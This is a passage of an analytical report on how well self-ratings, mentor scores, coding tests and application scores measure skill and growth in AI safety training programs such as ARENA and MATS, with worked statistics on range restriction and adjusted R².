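Participants in ARENA's seventh round rated their initial skills in reinforcement learning and evaluations higher than earlier groups had, which ARENA took as consistent with a particularly strong cohort. Participants in the eighth round gave themselves lower initial ratings, although they were the most academically senior group so far and ARENA had chosen them from 571 applicants. ARENA thought this was probably because many were doctoral students from other fields, who were especially aware of what they didn't know. Both explanations may be correct, but the ratings alone can't show which cohort was more skilled, because they can also reflect modesty or overconfidence.

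### The retrospective pretest

One partial remedy is the retrospective pretest, or then-test. At the end of a program, participants rate each skill as it is now and as they now think it was at the start, using the same standard for both ratings. Tom would now give his earlier self a 2 instead of a 4, and his gain would be four points, the same as Lena's. If he had also filled out an ordinary survey at the start, the evaluator could estimate his response shift by subtracting one starting rating from the other, as *Increased Effect Sizes in a Mindfulness- and Yoga-Based Intervention* explains. For Tom, the difference is two points.

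The method has its own problems. *Communication skills training and the conceptual structure of empathy among medical students*, which used it with 295 students in Japan, notes that people may misremember their starting level and tend to assume they must have learned something. Schiekirka, Anders and Raupach (2014), in *Assessment of two different types of bias*, also consider effort justification, in which someone who has worked hard for six weeks may remember starting lower than they did because that makes the effort seem worthwhile. A participant who learned nothing could then report a substantial gain. It is therefore safer to collect both starting ratings and publish both gains than to replace one with the other.

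On the last day of its seventh round, ARENA asked participants how accurately they had judged their own knowledge five weeks earlier. Roughly equal numbers said they had overestimated it, underestimated it, or judged it about right. In the eighth round, most thought they had been broadly accurate, a significant minority said they had underestimated their knowledge, and only two said they had overestimated it.

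If the eighth-round participants are right about this, response shift did not hide much of their progress, and the reported gains may be slightly too large. But ARENA asked only whether they had been wrong, not by how much or on which skills, so nobody can use the answers to correct the averages. A full retrospective pretest would add only one column to the final survey.

### Self-ratings and tested performance

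Other fields have compared self-ratings with test results many times. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses of how people's ratings of their ability relate to grades, test scores or supervisors' judgments, and found an average correlation of 0.29. If scores are normally distributed, this means that when two people are chosen at random, the one with the higher self-rating is also the better performer about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

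The correlation averaged 0.28 for self-ratings of specific abilities and 0.18 for broad ones. It averaged 0.32 for simple tasks and 0.20 for highly complex ones. These differences each come from only a few meta-analyses, and Zell and Krizan did not test them formally. Still, they suggest that a participant's self-rating on building a PPO agent is more informative than one on reinforcement learning in general. Self-ratings of research taste are probably among the least informative, because it is both broad and complex.

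Language learning was the main exception, with a correlation of 0.63. Zell and Krizan attribute this to constant feedback, since people who speak a language badly find out quickly. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, which covered 67 studies, found a lower but still relatively high correlation of 0.47. The correlation varied with the criteria people had for rating themselves and whether they had been trained in self-assessment. Programming also gives quick feedback, so self-ratings on coding tasks may be more accurate than the overall average suggests.

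These correlations describe how well self-ratings rank people. Zell and Krizan point out that they don't measure whether a whole group rates itself too high or too low. So a correlation of 0.29 doesn't refute ARENA's average gains, but it is a good reason not to use self-ratings to decide which of two graduates is the better engineer.

The evidence about satisfaction is more worrying for training programs. *Self-Assessment of Knowledge* (Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues, 2010) pooled studies from education and workplace training and found that self-rated knowledge was only moderately related to what people had learned. It was more closely related to their motivation and their satisfaction with the course. Self-ratings remained more closely related to motivation than to learning even when learners practiced rating themselves and received feedback on their accuracy. Nearly a third of the evaluation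 studies had treated self-ratings as evidence of learning.

In a commentary with the same title, Armstrong and Fukami report that the analysis covered 166 studies and 41,237 learners, three quarters of them university students. They add that self-ratings were closer to measured learning when people rated their current level than when they rated how much they had gained. This supports asking participants for their level twice, as ARENA does, rather than asking them about improvement, as MATS does.

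ARENA's participants rated their enjoyment at 9.3 out of 10 in the fifth round, 8.9 in the sixth, 9.7 in the seventh and 8.8 in the eighth. The two most enjoyable rounds also ended with the highest average self-ratings across the three main subjects. Four rounds are too few to tell whether enjoyment inflated the self-ratings or better teaching made those rounds both more enjoyable and more effective.

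### The Harvard physics experiment

Students' feeling of learning and their actual learning can even move in opposite directions. In *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning*, Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students in large introductory physics courses to either lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors or active instruction, in which students work on the material instead of mainly listening. Both groups received identical content and handouts, and the instructor did not try to convince anyone that either method was better.

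Students in the active classes learned more than those in the lectures but felt they had learned less. According to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, the lecture students agreed more strongly that they had enjoyed the class, had learned a great deal and had an effective instructor. The researchers repeated the experiment the following semester and got the same result. Almost 150 students took part in all. In *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, Deslauriers and McCarty advise teachers to tell students that mental struggle is a sign of deep learning. Students struggle much less in a smooth lecture, and they can mistake its clarity for their own understanding.

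Later studies disagree on how general this is. In a survey reported in *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5 percent of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 percent in classes with little. That fits the Harvard result, although the survey did not measure what students learned. But *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomized trial, found that students felt they learned more in the active sessions. One possible reason is that these students, who already had a bachelor's degree and a year of medical school, were better at judging their own learning. Most of ARENA's participants have at least as much education.

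The Harvard result matters most when organizers use ratings to change a course. Around ten of the 26 participants in ARENA's eighth round criticized the morning lectures, often for feeling rushed. One suggestion was to lengthen the lectures by cutting pair programming. This could make the day feel clearer and raise the ratings while participants learned less, and an organizer with only self-ratings would count the change as a success.

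### Good uses of self-ratings

Self-ratings are most useful for finding problems within a course. If participants still rate themselves at 4 for building a PPO agent after a week on reinforcement learning, the teachers should find out why. The same people rate several tasks on the same day, so differences in how strictly they judge themselves matter less than in a comparison between rounds or programs.

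Self-reports are also a reasonable measure of confidence and motivation, which affect what people do next. Participants in the eighth round rated their confidence that AI safety was the right field for them at 7.4 beforehand and 8.7 afterward. Their own answers are the most direct evidence of that confidence, though it may not last once they start applying for jobs.

The ratings make it plausible that ARENA's participants learned to do things they could not do before, since gains of four points on a specific programming task would be surprising if they had learned nothing. But the ratings can't show how much participants learned, how much of it they would have learned anyway, or which program teaches best. Programs could make the ratings more informative by checking them against performance. If ARENA picked ten participants at random on the last day and had them build a PPO agent without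 help, it would have a much better idea of what a self-rating of 9 means.

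## How mentors and senior researchers rate trainees

Mentors' ratings are an obvious check on trainees' self-ratings. MATS asks its mentors to score their fellows, and a set of 2026 analyses gives an unusually detailed view of those scores.

### The MATS analyses

MATS (2026) analyzed anonymized records from cohorts 6.0 to 10.0, which ran between summer 2024 and summer 2026, to decide how to select its autumn 2026 cohort. The resulting website, dated 10 May 2026, contains 31 short analyses. It lists no author, though its summary is in the first person. A note about a faulty application form ends with "Saved to project memory", which is the kind of note AI coding agents keep, so an agent may have done much of the analysis and writing.

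The text and the tables sometimes disagree. In MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the text says the share of applicants at bachelor's level grew, but the table shows it falling from 44 to 35 percent. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the text says application data explains less than 25 percent of the variation in mentor scores, but the table shows 8, 34 and 26 percent for the three cohorts. The tables are more likely to be right, because code probably calculated them directly from the data, while a person or a model had to interpret them to write the text.

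### Four scores, mostly one factor

MATS mentors score each fellow out of 10 on domain skill (technical ability in the fellow's own area), research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment (roughly, how far the fellow shares MATS's aim of reducing the risks from AI). They don't score research taste, communication or independence separately. A biomedical PhD program described in *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* asks thesis mentors about ten qualities, including creativity in designing experiments and the ability to turn observations into a presentable paper.

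More questions don't help if mentors answer them all the same way. Analysts can check for this with principal component analysis, which estimates how many separate things a set of scores measures. Each fellow has four scores. The first component is the weighted sum of those scores on which fellows differ most. The second is the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining differences, and so on up to four. If the four scores were unrelated, each component would carry about 25 percent of the variance, the standard measure of how much fellows differ. If mentors always gave a fellow the same score on all four questions, the first component would carry all the variance.

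| Cohort | Fellows rated | First component | Second component | Average score | Share averaging 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 95 | 62% | 21% | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7.0 | 76 | 60% | 23% | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8.0 | 106 | 66% | 22% | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9.0 | 93 | 69% | 21% | 7.52 | 40% |

In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, the first principal component of the four scores explains 60 to 69 percent of the variance in every cohort, although the text gives the upper end of the range as 80 percent. All four scores have nearly equal weight in this component, so it is close to a plain average. Its size implies an average correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between pairs of scores.

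MATS concluded that mentors rate fellows on a single axis of overall quality, and that the second component of the ratings is too small to interpret. In MATS's text, this component accounts for 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but in the table it accounts for 21 to 23 percent, about two to three and a half times as much as the third. If mentors were recording only overall quality plus random error, the last three components would be about equal. So mentors probably make at least one further distinction.

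Mentors' ratings may reflect a split between technical ability and engagement with AI safety. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares mentor scores with a coding test that fellows took as applicants. In cohort 8.0, fellows who did better on the test tended to get lower scores for safety knowledge and mission alignment, with a correlation of −0.33 in both cases. The correlations with domain skill and research execution were only −0.12 and −0.08. The pattern was weaker in cohort 7.0 and almost absent in cohort 9.0. Such a split would fit the assumption, shared by MATS's critics and defenders, that a fellow can be strong at execution and weak on strategy.

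### Halo effect or related skills

MATS attributes the overlap to a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a person affects their scores for separate qualities. A mentor who enjoys working with a fellow, or who got a good paper out of the summer, may give the fellow an 8 on every question without thinking much about each one.

But trainees who are strong in one skill could also actually be stronger in the others. Someone who knows the methods of their area will run experiments faster, and someone who has read the literature will waste less time on questions that others have answered. Mission alignment is harder to explain this way, since caring about AI risk doesn't make anyone better at debugging, though it might improve their research by making them work longer hours.

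Differences in how leniently mentors score would produce the same pattern. Suppose one mentor gives every fellow scores between 8 and 10, and another never goes above 7. Even if both distinguish carefully between the four qualities, the first mentor's fellows will score higher on all of them. A cohort has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows, so few mentors rate enough people for MATS to work out how lenient each one is.

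It would help to separate these explanations if a second rater, such as the fellow's research manager, filled out the same form as the mentor without the two talking to each other. If the overlap is mostly halo or leniency, the mentor's domain skill score will correlate more closely with the mentor's own mission alignment score than with the manager's domain skill score. If the skills really go together, the mentor's domain skill score will predict the manager's execution score almost as well as it predicts the mentor's own execution score. MATS already has some of the data, because more than one person evaluated some fellows, but the analysis averaged their scores, which hid whether they agreed. The two raters can still share an impression, especially if they have discussed the fellow all summer, so a stricter test would have strangers score the fellow's work without knowing whose it is.

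### Graded research plans as a second opinion

The closest MATS comes to that test is having reviewers other than the mentor grade each fellow's research plan, first called the Scholar Research Plan (SRP) and later the Final Research Plan (FRP). MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares those grades with the average mentor score. The rank correlation was 0.23 in cohort 7.0, 0.11 in 8.0 and 0.06 in 9.0.

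MATS interprets this as a decline, but each comparison includes only 72 to 98 fellows, so chance could easily explain the differences between cohorts. The figures do show that the two measures are very weakly related. Some of the gap is expected, because a good plan needs clear writing and a convincing argument that the work will reduce risk, and a fellow can write one and then execute it badly. MATS also changed the grading criteria for cohort 9.0. The grades may be unreliable too, and the analysis doesn't report whether two reviewers would give the same plan a similar grade.

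The grades predicted publications no better, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.08 that the text calls "generally positive". MATS concludes that mentor scores remain the cleaner measure of how a fellow did. That may be right, since a mentor sees much more than one document, but the disagreement between the two measures doesn't by itself show which one is inaccurate.

### Average scores and growth

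Mentor scores might be expected to rise if programs are choosing or training people better. Kidd said that scores at MATS had risen consistently. However, MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports an average of 7.20 in cohort 6.0, then 7.34, then 7.16 in cohort 8.0, the last to finish before Kidd wrote. Kidd may have been referring to earlier cohorts or a different question.

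The text describes the distributions as "remarkably stable", with 25 to 35 percent of fellows averaging 8 or more, but the share actually ranges from 22 to 40 percent. The top figure is from cohort 9.0, the first for which MATS added a partly centralized review of applications. That cohort's average is 0.36 points above cohort 8.0's, about two and a half times the standard error of the difference. This gap deserves some suspicion because it is the largest among the four cohorts, but the figures fit a modest improvement at least as well as no change.

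Neither result would be strong evidence of skill, because nobody has defined what a 7 means. Different mentors rate different cohorts, and those who return may compare this year's fellows with last year's. If so, when the fellows improve, the mentors' standards rise too and the average stays the same.

A more basic limit is that each fellow gets only one rating, which can't separate what they learned from what they could already do on arrival. To measure growth, MATS would also need a rating from early in the program, on the same scale.

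### The winter 2023–24 ratings and forecasts

An earlier form had several features that the current scores lack. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, describes a program in which 63 participants did research for ten weeks. Halfway through, mentors rated participants on technical depth (7.4 out of 10 on average), breadth of knowledge (6.9), research taste (7.2) and theory of change (7.0).

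Participants had rated themselves on the same four dimensions, using a scale with written descriptions. For research taste, a 5 meant they could tell when they were stuck but not necessarily find a better direction. An 8 meant they could usually find and pursue fruitful directions on their own, and a 10 meant they could lead a research team. For technical depth, a 5 was "Average for a researcher in this domain". If mentors used the same descriptions, they rated the typical participant, after five weeks, well above the average researcher in the domain, which sounds generous.

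At MATS, mentors tended to rate participants higher than participants rated themselves, but *Mentor and Undergraduate Student Comparisons of Students' Research Skills* found that students rated themselves higher than their faculty mentors did. MATS also had to estimate participants' halfway self-ratings by averaging their ratings from the start and end of the program. Participants reported an average gain of 1.35 points in research taste over the program, but mentors rated them only once, so the mentor ratings can't be used to check that gain.

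Mentors had seen a limited amount of the participants' work. The median participant estimated that their mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, which comes to about ten hours by the halfway point. Toward the end, one remote participant had one meeting a week, lasting 20 to 30 minutes.

Mentors also predicted what each participant could likely achieve within a year "if they wanted to". Of the 56 people they assessed, they thought 43 (77 percent) could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 23 could get a job offer from the safety team of an AI company, and nine could found a new safety research organization. These forecasts are more useful than a rating such as 7 out of 10 because other people can check whether the events happen. But the condition makes them hard to score, since a participant who never publishes may not have wanted to.

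Later publication records allow a rough check on the mentors' ratings. In the 2026 analyses, about 33 of the 51 alumni (65 percent) whose last cohort was 5.0 or 5.1, apparently this program and its extension, had at least one publication of any kind. Mentors had thought a somewhat larger share capable of a more demanding kind of paper. They weren't necessarily too optimistic, because some alumni had taken jobs where people seldom publish, and the tracker may have missed papers.

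Ten MATS alumni graded that cohort's research plans, giving up to 20 points for the threat model, 40 for the theory of change and 40 for the planned work. The median total was 76. Rocket and colleagues concluded from this that most participants could write an effective research plan. That may well be true, but the participants had attended a workshop on the assignment, and MATS had no plans from before the program for comparison. An audience that included other participants gave the final presentations an average score of 86. An average of 15 people scored each talk, enough to measure how much they agreed, but the retrospective doesn't report that.

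In summer 2023, MATS left mentors' ratings of research taste out of its report to keep it short, and added them only after a reader questioned how to interpret another score. By cohort 6.0, taste was no longer one of the four standard dimensions. The 2023 exchange also showed that people use a ten-point scale differently. The reader thought that 7s and 8s usually counted as neutral, but a MATS mentor replied that they had given those scores to people they were excited about.

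Mentors' endorsements also helped decide who got into the funded extension, and Rocket and colleagues note that this made some participants reluctant to tell their mentors about problems. Mentors who want a project to continue have a motive to rate the participant generously, and even an honest rating is less accurate when the participant hides problems.

### One senior researcher's ratings of 60 juniors

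Ratings could still be useful if they predict how people turn out. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (Lawrence Chan, 2023), a post urging newcomers not to give up after a rejection, offers some evidence. An unnamed senior safety researcher listed people they had met before 2021, 60 of whom had been junior and already motivated by AI safety. The researcher estimated how promising each of the 60 had seemed at the time, then rated how promising each seemed now, often after looking up what they had done since.

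On a ten-point scale, the researcher's later ratings averaged 0.05 points higher than the original ones, so the originals had not been too harsh or too kind overall. The changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. If they were normally distributed, the ratings of more than a quarter of the 60 people changed by at least 1.5 points, which is half the range between 5 and 8 where most ratings fell. The researcher had originally considered one of the two people who now seemed most promising somewhat above average and the other below average.

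The highest early ratings mostly stayed level or dropped slightly, while low ones tended to rise. This is regression to the mean, which appears whenever ratings contain error. An unusually high rating is more likely than most to include some good luck, which doesn't carry over to the next rating.

These numbers can't measure the noise precisely. The researcher reconstructed the early ratings from memory, knowing how everyone had turned out, and probably remembered some first impressions as more accurate than they were, which would make the noise look smaller than it was. On the other hand, the juniors had years to learn, find good colleagues or lose interest, so some of the change is real and not rating error. The early ratings also came mostly from brief contact. A mentor who has worked with someone for three months should rate them more accurately, though nobody has repeated the exercise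 with mentor ratings.

Longer observation doesn't entirely remove the problem. Beth Barnes, who ran the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, told Chan that she had often been very uncertain whom to keep, even after extended work trials. People's performance depended heavily on whether they worked from the office and how much energy she had put into managing them. Barnes also cared mainly about how fast people improved, which is harder to judge than how good they are. Similarly, a fellowship mentor may give a fellow a low score for poor results that the mentor's own neglect helped cause.

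### Supervisors' judgments and scored writing

The best test of mentors' judgment comes from doctoral education. *Faculty mentors’, graduate students’, and performance-based assessments of students’ research skill development* (Feldon, Maher and colleagues, 2014) asked science and engineering students and their faculty mentors about the students' research skills, then compared both groups' answers with independent scores of the students' research proposals.

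Mentors and students mostly named different strengths and weaknesses. When they mentioned the same skill, they disagreed about the student's ability in 44 percent of cases in the fall and 75 percent in the spring, so there is no sign that another half year together brought their views closer. In most categories, neither the mentors' views nor the students' matched the proposal scores more often than chance. *The [mis]perceptions of graduate student research skills* (Hurst and Feldon, 2010) had earlier reported a similar mismatch in a group that included education students.

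A smaller study from the same project shows how the scoring worked. Maher, Gilmore and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive Apprenticeship and the Supervision of Science and Engineering Research Assistants*, followed eight first-year doctoral students. Each submitted a proposal in early fall and a revised version in late spring. At least two raters with science or engineering degrees scored it on ten criteria, such as whether the hypotheses were testable and the design sound, and whether the student saw the limitations. The raters' agreement was between 0.6 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect, before they discussed their differences and agreed on a joint score.

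The supervisor of one student, whom the study calls Li, described him as "mature, diligent, and hardworking", which praises his character but wouldn't tell an employer whether he can design an experiment. Li's proposals showed that in the fall he was already at an intermediate level or better in experimental design and in placing his work in context, but a novice or below in everything else. By spring he had reached at least the intermediate level in every skill. The supervisor gave a better assessment of another student, Kate. He and Kate both named data analysis as her weakness, and it was also her lowest score in the fall.

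The proposals are also an imperfect standard. They test reasoning on paper, so a supervisor who valued a student's work at the bench could be right about something the raters never saw. Raters also knew whose proposal they were reading and usually scored the same student in both seasons, so expecting improvement may have influenced their scores. Even so, MATS found a similar result with its research plans, in a different field and with different graders. In both cases, supervisors' opinions were largely unrelated to those of the people who read the proposals.

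The proposals also suggest that research skills develop at different times. *Performance-based assessment of graduate student research skills* (Timmerman, Feldon and colleagues, 2013) reports that students seemed to learn early to use the literature and frame testable hypotheses, and only later to analyze data and draw conclusions from it. If fellows follow a similar path, a single overall score will hide the differences between skills that a mentor most needs to know about.

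### A better rating form

Mentors could fill out the form twice, in about the third week and at the end, but they would need to apply the same standard both times for the ratings to show growth. Mentors in the University of Louisville's clinical psychology program also rate students repeatedly, completing the *Mentor Evaluation of Student Research Progress* (2024) every semester for each graduate student in their lab. They judge students by their stage of development instead of against their peers. This is easier on beginners, but a student who meets expectations every semester would get the same rating every time, however much they had learned.

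Each point on the scale should describe something a mentor can observe. For research execution, a 4 might mean that the fellow can run an experiment someone else has designed, and a 7 that the fellow notices a flawed comparison before the mentor does. The mentor should give one example from the past month for each score. A mentor who never looked at the fellow's code should be able to answer "not observed", because guessing from a general impression introduces a halo effect.

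Mentors' forecasts should include a probability and a date, such as "a 60 percent chance of submitting a first-author paper by next December," so that they can be checked. After a few cohorts, MATS would know which mentors are overconfident. A record of these forecasts and their outcomes would also help with the standardized references that employers want. MATS should keep those references separate from the ratings it uses to evaluate its program, and tell mentors that the ratings won't affect anyone's place in the extension.

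The research manager could independently complete the same form for every fellow. At half an hour per form, this would take about 60 hours for a cohort of 120. Two outside reviewers could also score two short research proposals from each of 30 randomly chosen fellows, one from the first week and one from the last, with names and dates removed and the order shuffled.

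## Coding tests and application scores

A test can measure skill without relying on anyone's impression of a person. Alignment programs give nearly all their tests before admission, so the scores measure the skills participants arrived with. But if a test predicts how well fellows do research, it would be worth repeating at the end of a program to measure gains. MATS has released enough admissions data to check whether its coding test predicts research performance.

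### How MATS chose its summer 2026 cohort

The roughly 2,200 applicants to cohort 10.0 first described their background and motivation and chose research tracks. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short. Next, a language model scored the remaining applications against written criteria. On the empirical track, roughly the top 600 then applied to particular streams, each run by one or more mentors. The streams ranked the people they wanted, and MATS made about 120 offers.

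MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives the formula for the composite score that decided who went on, which runs from 0 to 4:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is itself a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (0.50), software engineering (0.30) and mathematics (0.20). MATS also multiplies the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matches the streams they picked, by 0.85 if it comes from an adjacent area and by 0.60 if it is more distant.

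Suppose Ines applied while she was still at the bank, and the model gave her 2 for machine-learning engineering, 4 for software engineering, 2 for mathematics, 3 for soft skills, and 2 for research in an adjacent area. Her technical execution score would be 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 2.6, and her research score would shrink to 1.7. Her composite would be 0.85 + 0.91 + 0.45 = 2.21, below the average of 2.46 among empirical applicants who reached the last stage. One more point for research would add 0.43, about as much as she would lose if her software engineering score fell from 4 to 0. The formula therefore gives little weight to her four years of professional programming.

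MATS checks its scores with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen selected applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unselected one. Random scores would give 0.5. Among all 1,683 empirical applicants, the composite had an AUC of 0.82 for predicting whether at least one stream ranked the applicant. Much of that is circular, because people with low composites rarely reached a stream. Among the 791 who did, the AUC was 0.68. That group was larger than 600 partly because MATS let some applicants in by other routes.

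MATS set the weights in its composite score by judgment. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* finds that weighting all five component scores equally works just as well, with an AUC of 0.675 against 0.674 for the chosen weights. Weights fitted to the data reach 0.71, but MATS apparently fitted and tested them on the same 480 applicants, which would inflate that figure.

MATS also proposes rejecting everyone below about the 30th or 40th percentile of the last stage, saying that streams almost never want them, but the table in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* doesn't support this. Streams ranked 19 percent of the applicants who scored in the lowest tenth and 30 percent of those in the third-lowest tenth. The bottom four tenths contained 33 of the 130 ranked applicants, so the proposed cutoff would have removed up to a quarter of the applicants mentors wanted.

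### The coding test and mentor ratings

Applicants to cohorts 7.0 to 9.0 also took a standardized programming test from CodeSignal. MATS found that test scores predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. Its staff call this the CodeSignal paradox. The table gives the figures, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. The intervals for the correlations were calculated for this report from the number of fellows.

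| Cohort | Applicants | AUC for admission | Fellows | Correlation with mentor rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 0.71 (0.63 to 0.78) | 57 | −0.11 (−0.36 to +0.16) |
| 8.0 | 894 | 0.70 (0.63 to 0.76) | 70 | −0.18 (−0.40 to +0.05) |
| 9.0 | 924 | 0.78 (0.74 to 0.82) | 71 | +0.02 (−0.21 to +0.25) |

The AUCs are less impressive than they look because they partly reflect reviewers' own use of the coding score. MATS also recorded a 0 for anyone who cheated, and reviewers presumably turned most cheaters down, which would raise the AUC even if honest scores had no influence. For cohort 10.0, which took a different CodeSignal test, MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports an AUC of 0.61 among applicants who reached the last stage. Adding the coding score to the composite raised its AUC by only 0.01.

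The correlations are also imprecise. For cohort 9.0, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.21 to +0.25. To calculate it, we convert the correlation r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). Here z is 0.022 and the standard error is 1/√68, or 0.121. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −0.216 to 0.260, which we convert back to correlations. A correlation of 0.25 would be useful, since the better coder of two fellows would get the higher rating about 58 percent of the time.

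The average correlation between coding scores and ratings across the three cohorts, weighted by cohort size, is −0.09, with an interval from −0.23 to +0.05. So MATS is right that among its fellows, better coding scores don't go with noticeably better ratings. MATS also concludes that it should drop the test or give it less weight in admissions, but that is a claim about applicants, and the correlations include only the few whom MATS admitted.

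### Range restriction

When a program admits mostly high scorers, the remaining differences in score are small and have less chance to show an effect. This is called range restriction. If the program selected on the test alone, a standard formula estimates the correlation R among all applicants from the correlation r among those admitted:

R = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Here u is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among those admitted. If r is 0.20 and u is 2, R is 0.40/√1.12, or about 0.38. A test that looks weak among fellows could therefore be quite good for choosing among applicants.

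This correction never changes the sign of a correlation, so it can't make the coding test's negative average positive. With u = 2, the average goes from −0.09 to −0.17, and even the top of its interval rises only from 0.05 to 0.11. But the formula assumes that MATS selected on coding alone. MATS also considered research experience, publications and motivation, and selecting on several qualities can change a correlation's sign.

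In a hypothetical pool of 100 applicants, 20 are strong coders, 20 are strong researchers, and the two skills are uncorrelated. Four people are strong at both, 16 only at coding, 16 only at research, and 64 at neither. A program admits the 36 who are strong in at least one skill. Only four of the 20 strong coders it admits are also strong researchers, but all of the other 16 people admitted are, because they would not have gotten in otherwise. A mentor who looked only at this cohort would conclude that strong coders tend to be weak researchers.

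The effect can even hide a strong positive relationship. Suppose coding and research scores are normally distributed and correlate at 0.5 among applicants, and a program admits the top tenth by the sum of the two. The correlation among those admitted is then about −0.33. Real admissions are much noisier, so the distortion at MATS is probably smaller, but it doesn't have to be large to turn a modest positive correlation into −0.09.

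MATS has sometimes advanced applicants to a later selection stage for strength in coding alone. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, 14 applicants who would otherwise have missed the last stage of the 10.0 selection reached it because their coding scores were in the top tenth. Streams ranked five of them (36 percent), compared with 19 percent of everyone at that stage. With only 14 people, the true rate could be anywhere from 16 to 61 percent, and a ranking shows that a mentor wanted an applicant, not that the applicant did well in the program.

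Mentor ratings mostly reflect one overall impression, so a better check would use an outcome closer to engineering. Anthropic and OpenAI ran a stream in cohort 10.0 that gave applicants a five-hour research-engineering task, designed independently of MATS's criteria. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* covers the 87 people who completed the task. Their task results correlated at +0.15 with the coding test and +0.05 with the composite, and both intervals include zero. These people had also passed several rounds of selection, so the correlations have the same weakness.

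To learn whether the test helps, MATS could admit a few applicants at random from among those with good research records and low coding scores, then compare them with the rest of the cohort. So far, the data justify ignoring coding scores when ranking admitted fellows, but they don't show that MATS would find equally good fellows without the test.

### Predicting ratings from the whole application

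MATS also tried to predict mentor ratings from everything it could quantify in an application. It reports the result as R², the share of the variation in ratings that the prediction accounts for. R² rises with every predictor, even a column of random numbers. With p random predictors and n people, it averages p/(n − 1), which matters when a cohort has about 60 fellows and MATS uses up to nine predictors. The usual correction is

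adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1)

| Cohort | Fellows | Predictors | R² | R² expected from random numbers | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| 8.0 | 67 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 9.0 | 55 | 9 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

In cohort 7.0, the application data did no better than random numbers. Only the result for 8.0 is statistically significant at the usual threshold. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives smaller sample sizes of 37 and 58 for the first two cohorts, which would lower their adjusted values to −0.07 and 0.22. The adjusted values, unlike the raw ones, fit MATS's summary of less than 25 percent.

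Some of the information in applications does seem to predict mentor ratings. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* compares two ways of summarizing applications. In one, human reviewers score research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. In the other, a language model counts how many skills on a résumé the applicant has only encountered, has applied or has mastered. After adjustment, the human scores account for 12 percent of the variation in mentor ratings in both cohorts, and the résumé counts for about 1 percent. Twelve percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, which would help MATS choose between candidates but still leave it wrong about many.

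Even adjusted values describe only the cohort used to fit the equation. A stricter test would be to fit an equation on cohort 8.0 and use it unchanged to predict ratings in cohort 9.0. MATS already has the data to do this.

### Medical scientists and student fellowships

*Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) used that stricter method on a much larger group and found less. The researchers fitted equations to data from 70 percent of 4,659 graduates of 80 American programs that train doctors to do research, then tested the equations on the rest. College grades, medical school admission test scores and years between college and the program did not predict who finished on time, who ended up in a research workplace, or who spent at least half their time on research. In a second set of 593 people from two universities, the admissions committees' scores, which took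 interviews into account, didn't help predict who would drop out.

Brass and colleagues acknowledge that everyone in the study had been admitted. Range restriction can't be the whole explanation, because grade averages in the national data ran from 2.09 to 4.00. But a committee that admits someone with a 2.5 probably saw another strength, such as unusual research experience, so selection on several qualities could still hide an effect of grades.

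In their figures for ordinary medical students, 93 percent of those with grade averages just below 3.0 and modest test scores graduate within five years, compared with 97 percent of those near the top on both. Another possibility, then, is that a test identifies people who lack the basics but does little to predict how well anyone above that level will do. If coding works the same way in alignment research, MATS should give its test a pass mark and ignore differences above it.

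Smaller studies of student fellowships mostly have too few participants to prove much. McCurdy and Woodside helped run an introductory fellowship for Yale's effective altruism group, which discusses how to do the most good. They compared admitted students' interview scores with how involved those students later became in the group. In four rounds, the correlations were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. With around 15 fellows in a round, the confidence interval around 0.10 runs from about −0.43 to +0.58. A commenter objected that the scores could still help choose among applicants even if they don't predict involvement among those admitted. The commenter compared this to professional basketball, where height hardly predicts players' salaries but teams are still right to prefer tall players.

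McCurdy and Woodside replied that in some rounds they had admitted most of the people they interviewed, so the comparison with basketball only partly applied. The following fall they admitted everyone they interviewed, which would let them check the scores without this problem. Organizers of a similar fellowship at the London School of Economics got more encouraging results. Their interviews predicted how well students did in discussions, though most of their scores for written answers predicted nothing. The interviews were group discussions, so applicants were already doing some of what they would do in the program.

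### Learning to code with an AI assistant

A coding test is also harder to interpret when a model can do the coding. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin measured what people learn when AI helps them code. Shen did the work as an Anthropic fellow, so the trial is a product of an alignment training program.

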